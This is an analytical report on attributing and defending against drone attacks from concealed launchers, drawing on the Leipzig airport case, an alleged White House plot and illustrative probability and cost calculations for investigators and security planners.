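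The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) cites German media reports that investigators found a man's DNA inside a tin that held explosives and on an antenna in a tree near the airport. The DNA matched records in Finnish and Lithuanian police databases. Investigators believe the man entered Germany on a tourist visa from the Italian consulate in Minsk.

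They suspect another man of organising the attack. He flew into Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig in a rental car and left the country two days before the attack. *Welt am Sonntag*, which had obtained investigation files, reported that German agencies believe he is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service (cited in The Insider, *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence*, 2026). The agencies knew of his possible ties to the GRU when he arrived but did not watch him. The reports disagree about both men's citizenship, but under the rules on state responsibility this matters less than whom they were working for.

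Germany formally blamed Russia on 1 September, four weeks after the attack. *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack* (Burke and Ford, 2026) quotes the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, as saying that Germany recognised the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonation systems from other Russian operations and the war in Ukraine. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, cited police work, the pattern of the crime and intelligence findings. He said that "low-level agents" had acted on behalf of Russian state authorities.

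If Dobrindt is right, Russia is responsible under Article 8 because the agents acted on its instructions. If the suspected organiser is a GRU officer and was acting in that role, Article 4 applies and there is no need to prove control over a private person. Under the International Court's test, supplying equipment and expertise would not be enough by itself to attribute the agents' conduct to Russia.

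n-tv's *Russland weist Verantwortung für Drohnenvorfall zurück* (2026) reports that Russia's embassy called the incident a staged provocation that served Kyiv. Putin later said somebody had planted the evidence. *Russia’s SVR* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carried a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service that NATO countries' own agencies had found no evidence of Russian involvement. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte had said the opposite two weeks earlier.

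The public evidence that these two men were involved is fairly strong, especially the DNA inside the tin. The evidence that they worked for the GRU is weaker for outsiders, who have only ministers' statements and press accounts of secret files. Russian responsibility is much more likely than a staged attack, because whoever staged it would have had to involve or imitate both men, including a suspected GRU officer whose journey fitted the timing.

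*Explosives found meters from the drone that crashed* (Zoria, 2026) reports that investigators matched a device found near Wunstorf, a German air base for transport aircraft, to those at Leipzig. A match would help to connect the two attacks. The article also reports that the drone may have been there for up to two years. After that long, cameras will probably have overwritten their footage and witnesses will remember little, so much of the evidence about who left a weapon can be lost while the weapon is still in place.

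### How much each clue adds

Investigators can avoid giving weak clues too much weight by starting with the odds that a suspect was responsible and multiplying those odds by a factor for each clue. The factor is the chance of seeing the clue if the suspect did it, divided by the chance of seeing it if somebody else did.

Suppose drones fly from a merchant ship and attack a port. Because of its motives and past conduct, investigators put the odds at 3 to 1 that state A was responsible, or 75 per cent. The figures for the clues are invented too:

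- **Drone type.** A would use this common model in 60 per cent of such attacks and other likely attackers in 30 per cent, so the factor is 2.
- **Ship ownership.** A vessel with owners linked to A would be nearby 90 per cent of the time if A was responsible. Such ships pass so often that one would be there 75 per cent of the time anyway. The factor is 1.2.
- **Intercepted control link.** Investigators would pick up a link leading to A's operators in 60 per cent of attacks by A, and evidence that wrongly pointed to them in 3 per cent of attacks by others. The factor is 20.

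| Evidence so far | Starting at 3 to 1 for A | Starting at 1 to 3 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Motive and past conduct | 75% | 25% |
| Plus drone type | 86% | 40% |
| Plus ship ownership | 88% | 44% |
| Plus intercepted control link | 99.3% | 94% |

The drone type and ship bring the odds to 3 × 2 × 1.2, or 7.2 to 1, which is about 88 per cent. A government that made 100 accusations at that level of confidence would expect about 12 to be wrong. Most of that confidence comes from the starting odds. An analyst who initially thought A was an unlikely culprit would still be below 50 per cent after the same two clues.

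The intercepted link raises the odds to 144 to 1 and largely resolves the two analysts' disagreement. A fully autonomous weapon may have no link to intercept, in which case their estimates would remain at 88 and 44 per cent.

Failing to intercept a link to A can also mislead investigators. If the drones had pilots, it is mild evidence in A's favour. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.97, which lowers the probability that A was responsible from 88 per cent to about 75. If the drones were autonomous, the missing signal is not evidence either way. Investigators therefore need to examine the wreckage for signs of autonomy before they interpret it.

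Multiplying the factors works only if the clues are independent. If analysts identified a blurred shape in a video as A's drone because A's ship was nearby, they have counted the ship twice. Without the drone type as a clue, the odds are 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78 per cent.

### False flags

In a false-flag attack, the attacker leaves evidence that points to someone else. A concealed commercial platform makes this easier because civilian ships and vehicles change owners, and an attacker can buy or capture another country's drones.

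Suppose the other likely attackers want to frame A and would choose A's usual drone as often as A would. The factor for drone type in the calculation then falls from 2 to 1, and the probability before any intercept is again 78 per cent. Suppose they could also fake the control link well enough that misleading evidence would appear in 12 per cent of their attacks instead of 3. The factor for the control link then falls from 20 to 5. The odds that A was the attacker are still 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent, so evidence that might have been forged can still be valuable if forging it is difficult.

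Investigators should give the most weight to evidence that an impostor would find hard to create in advance. Anyone can paint a symbol on a drone or claim to speak for an armed group, but it is much harder to arrange border records in several countries, a rental contract and phone data that all agree. At Leipzig, the drone parts alone would not exclude a Ukrainian deception, because Ukraine captures Russian equipment, but the suspected organiser's travel is harder to explain as part of one.

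A theory about false flags can also become impossible to disprove. Edwards and colleagues note that Russian drones would fit their account of the flights over Europe, but that Russia might have used commercial models to hide its role. Both are possible, but if analysts would blame Russia whichever type they found, the drone type has a factor of 1 and cannot strengthen the case.

An attacker may also claim that the attack was a false flag operation. An accused government's refusal to give access to a ship or a named suspect's employment record is only weak evidence of guilt, because innocent governments also protect their military secrets.

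### Private confidence and public proof

Governments often know more than they can publish without exposing their sources. An intercepted call may identify the attacker, but publishing it would reveal which phone is being monitored. If only three people could have known the plan, publishing its details could expose an informant among them. Dobrindt refused to explain how the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport was linked to Russian intelligence because the investigation needed "the highest level of information protection". The Kyiv Independent's *Germany officially blames Russia for drone attack attempt at Leipzig airport* quotes him as citing clear indications from Germany's own services and partner agencies.

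The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026) calls Russia the perpetrator and lists the measures against it, but presents no evidence of its own. Rutte accepted Germany's evidence as clear. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland had demanded proof, but German voters could not see the evidence Germany had shown its allies.

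Sharing intelligence confidentially can also persuade other governments before an attack. Ukrainian media reported in September 2026 that the CIA had warned several governments about drone launches from civilian ships. Confidential sharing is much less effective at persuading a hostile public. Edwards and colleagues found that many governments informally believed Russia was responsible for some of the drone sightings in Europe but would not say so officially.

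The proof a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. It can search a ship on reasonable suspicion, if the law allows. Germany closed a Russian consulate and ended the lease of a Russian cultural centre, steps it could reverse if its attribution proved wrong. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so 88 per cent would be a poor basis for one.

Edwards and colleagues think European attribution is too slow to deter the next attack, and German opposition politicians accused their government of timidity over Leipzig. But details released early can quickly become doubtful, as the prosecutors' statement about a mid-air collision did. A government can avoid some of these problems by publishing answers to the four questions as it reaches them. For example, it might say after a week that it knows who made the drone, and name a state later.

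A government can publish evidence for an attribution without revealing its secret sources. It can release serial numbers, a vehicle's route and photographs of parts, and let foreign experts examine the wreckage. If secret information first led police to a rental car, the government can still publish the rental record. It should also say which conclusions depend on intelligence it is withholding.

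### Whether intent and context are enough

Many officials would say that this detail seldom changes the conclusion about who attacked. Few governments have the means and the motive to attack a particular bomber base, and the timing often narrows the list further. An attack meant to pressure an enemy also works better if the enemy knows who did it. On this view, concealment protects the launcher until it fires but does little to hide the attacker's identity afterwards. Spiderweb supports this, because Ukraine would have been the obvious suspect even if it had said nothing.

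Inferring the attacker from context is a strong argument in a war between two states, but a weaker one in peacetime. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many Western politicians suspected Russia, whose conduct seemed to fit. German investigators later traced a chartered civilian yacht, and its rental led them to pursue Ukrainian suspects instead.

Context also provides little evidence of who gave the order. It may point to Iran without showing whether Iranian forces launched the weapons themselves or gave them to an allied group, and legal attribution can depend on which they did. Sweden's military representative to NATO, Lieutenant General Jonny Lindfors, told Burrows that launches from the shadow fleet were "a reasonable assumption", but that attributing drones to one country or actor was often "almost impossible".

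The starting odds in the calculation already account for intent and context, so an official who reaches 88 per cent and then adds that A also had a motive is counting the motive twice. Officials can make better use of context by deciding which shipping company, bank account or border crossing to check first, before the records disappear.

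## Building a threat model for states and non-state groups

An investigator has one attack to explain, but a security planner has to prepare for attacks that nobody has launched yet. Planners do this with a threat model, a written estimate of who could attack a particular place, what they would need and where a defender could stop them. For concealed launchers, the planner needs answers to seven questions:

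1. Who is the actor, and what do they want?
2. Can they get munitions and explosives?
3. How would they bring the weapons within range?
4. How many operators would they need?
5. Which targets suit their aim?
6. Who could discover the preparations, and when?
7. What would happen if some of the weapons got through?

The first answer affects most of the others. A government that wants to frighten voters may need only one visible explosion, while one that wants to cripple a bomber fleet needs dozens of accurate hits. The planner should also note the evidence for each answer, so that colleagues can tell guesses from facts established in court or by examining a captured weapon.

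### A state: the reported CIA warning

On 23 September 2026, the Spanish newspaper El Mundo reported that the CIA had warned European governments about a possible Russian drone attack on Spain, France or Italy. *CIA warns Southern Europe of Russian attack with drones* (Khoroshavin, 2026) describes the alleged plan, in which merchant ships in the Mediterranean would carry small Gerbera drones in standard containers and launch them from international waters, 200 to 300 kilometres off the coast.

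The sourcing is thin. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CIA warned Italy, Spain and France of possible Russian drone attacks* (2026) takes its main details from an anonymous source close to Lithuania's defence ministry. It also cites diplomatic sources in an unnamed Baltic country and several defence analysts. Nobody from the CIA has publicly confirmed the details, and Höller (2026) noted in *CIA warned Europe of Russian drone attack* that the report had no independent corroboration.

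Two of the three governments objected. President Macron said on television that the CIA had not given France this information, although the Ukrainian agency UNN reports that he called an attack on Europe plausible. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, wrote that the alarm helped no one. Meduza's *No one needs more fuel on the fire* (2026) quotes him as adding that "there's no evidence to back it up", but Khoroshavin translates the same words as "is not confirmed". Khoroshavin's version is much weaker, because a minister can call a report unconfirmed while his intelligence services are still checking it.

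Neither statement rules out a CIA warning to Lithuania. Analysts speaking anonymously also told El Mundo that France had taken the warning seriously and raised its readiness. That is hard to reconcile with Macron's denial unless France heard of the warning from someone else. Everyone involved had a motive. Ministers in Paris and Rome wanted to avoid panic, and Baltic officials have long wanted southern Europe to worry more about Russia. Vladimir Putin said Russia did not threaten European countries.

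The accounts also disagree about the weapon. All but Meduza name the Gerbera, while Meduza names the Geran-5, a much larger jet-powered drone. Meduza also describes a Russian pro-war Telegram post about supplying Geran-5s to Algeria, so it may have confused the two stories. A planner should keep both drones in the model until better evidence appears, because they would do very different amounts of damage.

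A Gerbera drone carries only four or five kilograms of explosive, so ten would carry at most 50, less than half the weight of one Naval Strike Missile's warhead. The Maritime Executive's *CIA Warns of Russian Plans for Ship-Based Drone Strikes* therefore treats the plan as intimidation. One drone could still start a fire or close an airport, and all three countries hold elections in 2027.

Russia has the drones and the ships. Sweden's military had already traced one drone to a Russian spy ship, and Germany's account of the Leipzig attack suggests that Moscow would accept the risk of using explosives on NATO territory. The plan would need few operators, since a drone can fly to a fuel depot's coordinates without a pilot. This evidence makes the plan credible but does not show that anyone had ordered it.

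Counts of suspicious flights are less useful for a threat model than they seem. The i Paper's *Putin is flying spy drones over critical UK sites* (2026) cites 56 incidents in 18 months involving drones that may have come from shadow-fleet ships, against 31 in the previous three years, and calls this an 80 per cent increase. The monthly rate more than tripled, from about 0.9 to 3.1, because the second period was half as long. But Burrows reports that sightings peaked in late 2025, when people across Europe were looking for drones. The incidents were also suspected surveillance flights, so they can't be used as a rate of armed attacks.

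The defender's best chance of stopping an attack would be before the launch, in port or through an informant. Once at sea, a ship within 300 kilometres of a port on a straight coast could be anywhere in an area of about 141,000 square kilometres. After the launch, the drones would need one to two hours to arrive. The defender could have far more warning than the Russian air bases had in 2025, but only if radar detected a small drone flying low over water.

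An earlier American alert had even less detail. In late February 2026 the FBI told police in California that Iran had "allegedly aspired" to attack the state with drones from an unidentified vessel if the United States struck Iran, according to Latin Times' *Intel Report Reveals When Ukraine Could Face Russia's Ultimate Drone Goal* (2026). The alert did not specify targets or timing. Planners with such a warning can check which ships are nearby and who is on duty, but they have little basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

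### Proxies and armed groups

Armed groups have used attack drones for about a decade, mostly without disguising the launchers. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters, each of which needed a pilot nearby. The head of US Special Operations Command later said that Iraqi troops had faced about 70 drones in 24 hours, with up to 12 overhead at once.

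Groups with a state sponsor can reach much further. The United States blamed Iranian-backed militias for a drone attack that killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024. That July, the Houthis hit Tel Aviv from Yemen, more than 1,500 kilometres away, and killed one man. In October, a drone launched by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah killed four soldiers at an Israeli training base. Long-range drones usually fly to coordinates, so these groups did not need a pilot for every weapon.

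The non-state groups needed territory. A group that controls a town can run workshops, store explosives and test drones without hiding from the police. It would want a concealed launcher mainly to strike beyond its normal range or to help its sponsor deny involvement. It would then have to recruit drivers and rent buildings in a country where it has no such protection.

A planner should consider separately what a sponsor would choose to supply. A government may readily give a group motors and circuit boards, which are hard to trace, but hesitate to hand over a factory-built container launcher whose serial numbers lead back to its own army. Seizures of parts bound for the Houthis fit this pattern, but the group could also be importing parts because local assembly is cheaper.

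Most drone attacks by armed groups kill few people, but on 5 October 2023 drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 80. Nobody claimed responsibility, and the government blamed armed groups. Hundreds of people were standing together in the open, so the attackers did not need a large swarm.

### A small cell: the alleged plot against the White House event

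On 14 June 2026 the White House hosted UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show. Two days later the US Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* announced charges over an alleged plan to attack it. By July eight men faced charges of conspiring to support terrorists and conspiring to commit murder, according to the department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men* (2026). The charges are unproven. Two of the men pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial for 14 September, according to WMRN's *White House UFC Attack Plot Suspects Enter Plea* (2026).

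Prosecutors say the group meant to use explosive drones to force an evacuation and then shoot officials as they left. One of the men arrested said they hoped to cause enough chaos to bring down the government. The court documents don't describe a disguised truck or container, so the plot did not involve a concealed commercial launch platform, but the case shows in unusual detail what a small group may find difficult.

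The drones were the weakest part of the alleged plan. In a group chat, one defendant allegedly wrote that $1,300 would pay for the drones and the charges. The plan called for five drone operators, which works out to $260 per operator, less than half the cheapest price CSIS gives for a Spiderweb drone. Another man, whom the FBI considers the organiser, allegedly said that he had one drone and was working on more. DroneXL (2026) found no confirmed explosive drones in the first complaints, although agents had seized rifles and the group had allegedly collected thousands of rounds of ammunition. *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack* (Smyth and Tucker, 2026) reports that it is unclear from the records how close the men came to being able to attack.

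The group was also short of people. Five teams of three would have needed 15, nearly twice the number charged. At least one defendant allegedly knew how to build and fly drones, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*, but the five teams would have needed five operators.

Parents exposed the alleged plot. The Washington Examiner's *Mother’s tip helped unravel White House UFC drone plot*, citing an affidavit, reports that a 19-year-old's father told police his son had met a group online and planned to travel to join them. Police learned of the threat on 10 June, four days before the event, and found other members through the son's phone. Prosecutors say that after the son's arrest, a man due to travel with him was still willing to go and arranged another lift. The remaining members told each other that their "work trip" was off only after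 more arrests.

A more careful group might have told no relatives and bought no conspicuous equipment. The case is good evidence of how police can uncover a plot once they have one name, but weak evidence that they would get a name in a future case.

The table gives provisional answers for the three actors.

| | State using merchant ships | Armed group or proxy | Small cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions and explosives | Has both | Builds or receives them | Explosives are the main obstacle |
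| Approach | Ship in international waters | Usually from territory it holds | By car, with the weapons |
| Operators | Few for fixed targets | Few for long range; one per quadcopter | One per drone, and skills are scarce |
| Likely targets | Airports, ports, fuel depots | Bases, ships, cities | Officials and crowds |
| Likely discovery | Informants, ship tracking | Supply routes, agents | Family, friends, online chats |
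| Consequences | Disruption; possible crisis between states | Usually few deaths, occasionally dozens | Deaths in a crowd, with or without drones |
| Quality of evidence | Anonymous sources, but proven capability | Many attacks and captured weapons | Court documents, untested at trial |

### What autonomy changes

Autonomous guidance would save the most labour in a large simultaneous attack. A handful of people could launch 50 drones at once if the drones found their own targets, whereas 50 piloted drones would need 150 to 300 people at current crew sizes.

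Autonomous drones would have no control link to jam, although they might still depend on satellite navigation. They would also send no video signal that the defender could intercept as an early warning.

None of this provides explosives, moves them across a border or reveals where the target aircraft will be parked. Autonomy may add work, because someone has to collect pictures of the target and test the software, and test flights attract attention. It helps little against a building or a fuel tank, since coordinates are enough.

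How much autonomy reduces the risk of exposure by an informer depends on where the pilots are. In the alleged White House plot, the five drone operators would have been members of the cell. If each of 15 members had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Without the five operators, it would be about 40 per cent. A state's pilots can work from their own country, as Ukraine's did in 2025, so replacing them with software would not reduce the number of drivers or warehouse owners involved in the country under attack.

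### Warnings of mass attack by small groups

*Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that the AI researcher Stuart Russell helped make, shows swarms of tiny autonomous drones hunting down students and politicians. It illustrates a serious concern that a small group could one day kill thousands. A gunman can fire only one rifle at a time, but if software replaces the pilot, the number of weapons one person can launch depends mostly on money.

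No non-state group has come close to matching Ukraine's launch of more than a hundred drones from hidden trucks, which a state security service spent 18 months preparing. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives went off near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a parade in Caracas, and officials reported seven injured soldiers. The alleged White House plotters said they had one drone.

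The Homs attack is the strongest evidence for the warnings, because it shows that drones can kill dozens in a crowd without any known advance in autonomy. But armed groups held territory in Syria, so the attack does not show that a cell hiding from police in a peaceful country could do the same.

The money and explosives needed also grow with the number of weapons. At CSIS's lowest price, a thousand drones would cost $600,000, and charges the size of the one at Leipzig would add up to 600 kilograms of explosive. Buying that much explosive unnoticed would be much harder than finding recognition software. Past attacks are a poor guide if a government supplies the explosives, or if the group needs only a few drones. For most public events, planners should prioritize those two cases over a home-made swarm of thousands.

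### A defender's calculation

In this illustration, an attacker prepares 50 drones to strike an air base. The planner estimates a 50 per cent chance that someone discovers the plan first and stops all of them. Otherwise 80 per cent of the drones launch, 50 per cent of those keep their guidance, and 50 per cent of those hit something valuable. The average is:

50 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 hits

If autonomy lets 90 per cent keep their guidance, the average rises to 9. The defender could bring it back to 5 by raising the chance of earlier discovery from 50 to about 72 per cent.

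These percentages are invented, but they are not far from Spiderweb's. Ukraine launched about 78 per cent of its drones and hit between 19 and 35 aircraft for every 100 drones launched, compared with 25 drone hits per 100 launched in the example.

Halving the share of drones that get past a step has the same effect on the average number of hits, whichever step it is. Earlier discovery matters more because it stops all the drones at once. The average of 5 hits combines a half chance of none with a half chance of about 10. If one hit would be a disaster, as with a crowd or a fuel store, the planner should look at the chance of at least one hit.

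| Change to the example | Average hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50% |
| Autonomy raises guidance to 90% | 9 | 50% |
| Local defences halve the hit rate to 25% | 2.5 | 50% |
| Earlier discovery rises to 75% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Guidance at 90% and discovery at 75% | 4.5 | 25% |

If an attack begins undiscovered, each of the 50 drones has a 20 per cent chance of hitting. The chance that all of them miss is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Local defences that halve the hit rate save many aircraft, but at least one drone will still almost certainly hit.

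This advantage shrinks when the attack is small. With three drones, the chance of at least one hit is about 24 per cent. Local defences that halve the hit rate lower it to 14 per cent, nearly as much as raising discovery to 75 per cent, which lowers it to 12. A planner protecting a public event from a small cell should therefore set different priorities from an air force expecting 50 drones.

The calculation treats the drones as independent of one another, but a jammer could stop all of them or none. In that case the average would still be five hits, but it would come from a 25 per cent chance of about 20. The chance of earlier discovery is the least certain figure in the model, because nobody knows how many plots go unnoticed. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the average could range from nine hits to one.

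### Protective measures and their costs

| Measure | Step it acts on | Effect of autonomy on it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and tips | Planning | Small, unless the plot needs fewer people | Small, disciplined groups |
| Control of explosives and components | Acquisition | None | State suppliers; parts with civilian uses |
| Cargo checks | Transport | None | Volume of freight; assembly inside the country |
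| Local sensors | Flight | Radio detectors may miss a drone without a link | Short warning |
| Jammers | Guidance | Much weaker | Interference with other radio users |
| Interceptors | Flight | More targets arrive together | Number ready to fire |
| Shelters and dispersal | Impact | Little or none | Cost; more sites to guard |

Intelligence has the best record among foiled attacks, including the alleged White House plot and those Russia's FSB reported. DroneXL points out that investigators, not a sensor, stopped the White House plot. That does not show that the sensors would have failed, because they were never tested against a drone. The cost of an investigation is hard to establish because agencies rarely publish it. Making it easy for worried parents to reach the police is probably among the cheapest improvements.

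Controls on explosives are most useful against small cells. European Union rules restrict the public's access to certain chemicals and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The alleged White House plotters had plenty of guns but no confirmed explosive drones, which is consistent with explosives being harder to get than guns, although the men may have run out of time. These controls do little against a state. One of the drones at Leipzig carried traces of a military explosive, which its senders did not need to buy from a retailer. Controls on components are weaker still, because motors, batteries and cameras have millions of lawful buyers.

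Officers get far more from checking cargo after a tip than from checking all of it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that scanning every US-bound container could cost as much as $32 billion over ten years. The scans would also miss any drone assembled inside the country.

**Local sensors** can save lives even when nobody can stop the weapon. On 28 October 2026 three sea drones sank the container ship *Contship Jet* off Bulgaria. *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says* (Cook, 2026) reports that a French patrol aircraft had spotted the drones about half an hour earlier, which gave the 18 crew time to leave, and no one was hurt. Sea drones are slower than most aircraft, so an airport should not count on as much warning.

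Someone also has to act on what the sensor detects. Israel's military said it had detected the Houthi drone that hit Tel Aviv in 2024, but that because of human error nobody classified it as a threat or sounded the alarm. DroneXL describes a $500 million counter-drone programme run by FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, and a new law that lets state and local police disable drones at large gatherings. Buying equipment will not be enough unless those police also train to decide within a minute or two.

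A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, whereas Ukrainian companies sell interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars. Only the interceptor drones make financial sense against a $1,000 quadcopter, but the defender needs enough of them in the air at once. Autonomy makes that harder by letting the attacking quadcopters arrive together.

Shelters protect aircraft however a drone finds its target, and they hide bombers from recognition software. Russia built hangars at its Khmeimim base in Syria after the attacks of 2018. Hangars for large bombers cost much more than those for fighters, and dispersing aircraft requires spare airfields, which Russia lacks for its biggest aircraft. Neither shelters nor dispersal helps protect a crowd, but organisers of an outdoor event can plan several evacuation routes and protect the people using them, since the alleged White House plotters wanted the drones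 to drive people towards gunmen.

Costs are easier to compare across a whole country than at one base. If a country has 20 bases, each with a 5 per cent chance that someone will plan the autonomous 50-drone attack against it, the country should expect one planned attack, with an average of 9 hits. Sensors and interceptors that halve the hit rate for $20 million per base would cost $400 million and prevent an average of 4.5 hits, or about $89 million per hit prevented. If an extra $20 million of intelligence work raised the chance of discovering the plan from 50 to 75 per cent, it would prevent the same number of hits for about $4.4 million each, because it covers every base at once.

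Nobody knows whether $20 million would buy that much discovery. When intelligence fails, an undefended base in this example takes 18 hits, and halving the hit rate would prevent nine of them. A government could therefore spend first on intelligence, then on shelters and interceptors at the few bases whose aircraft it cannot replace.
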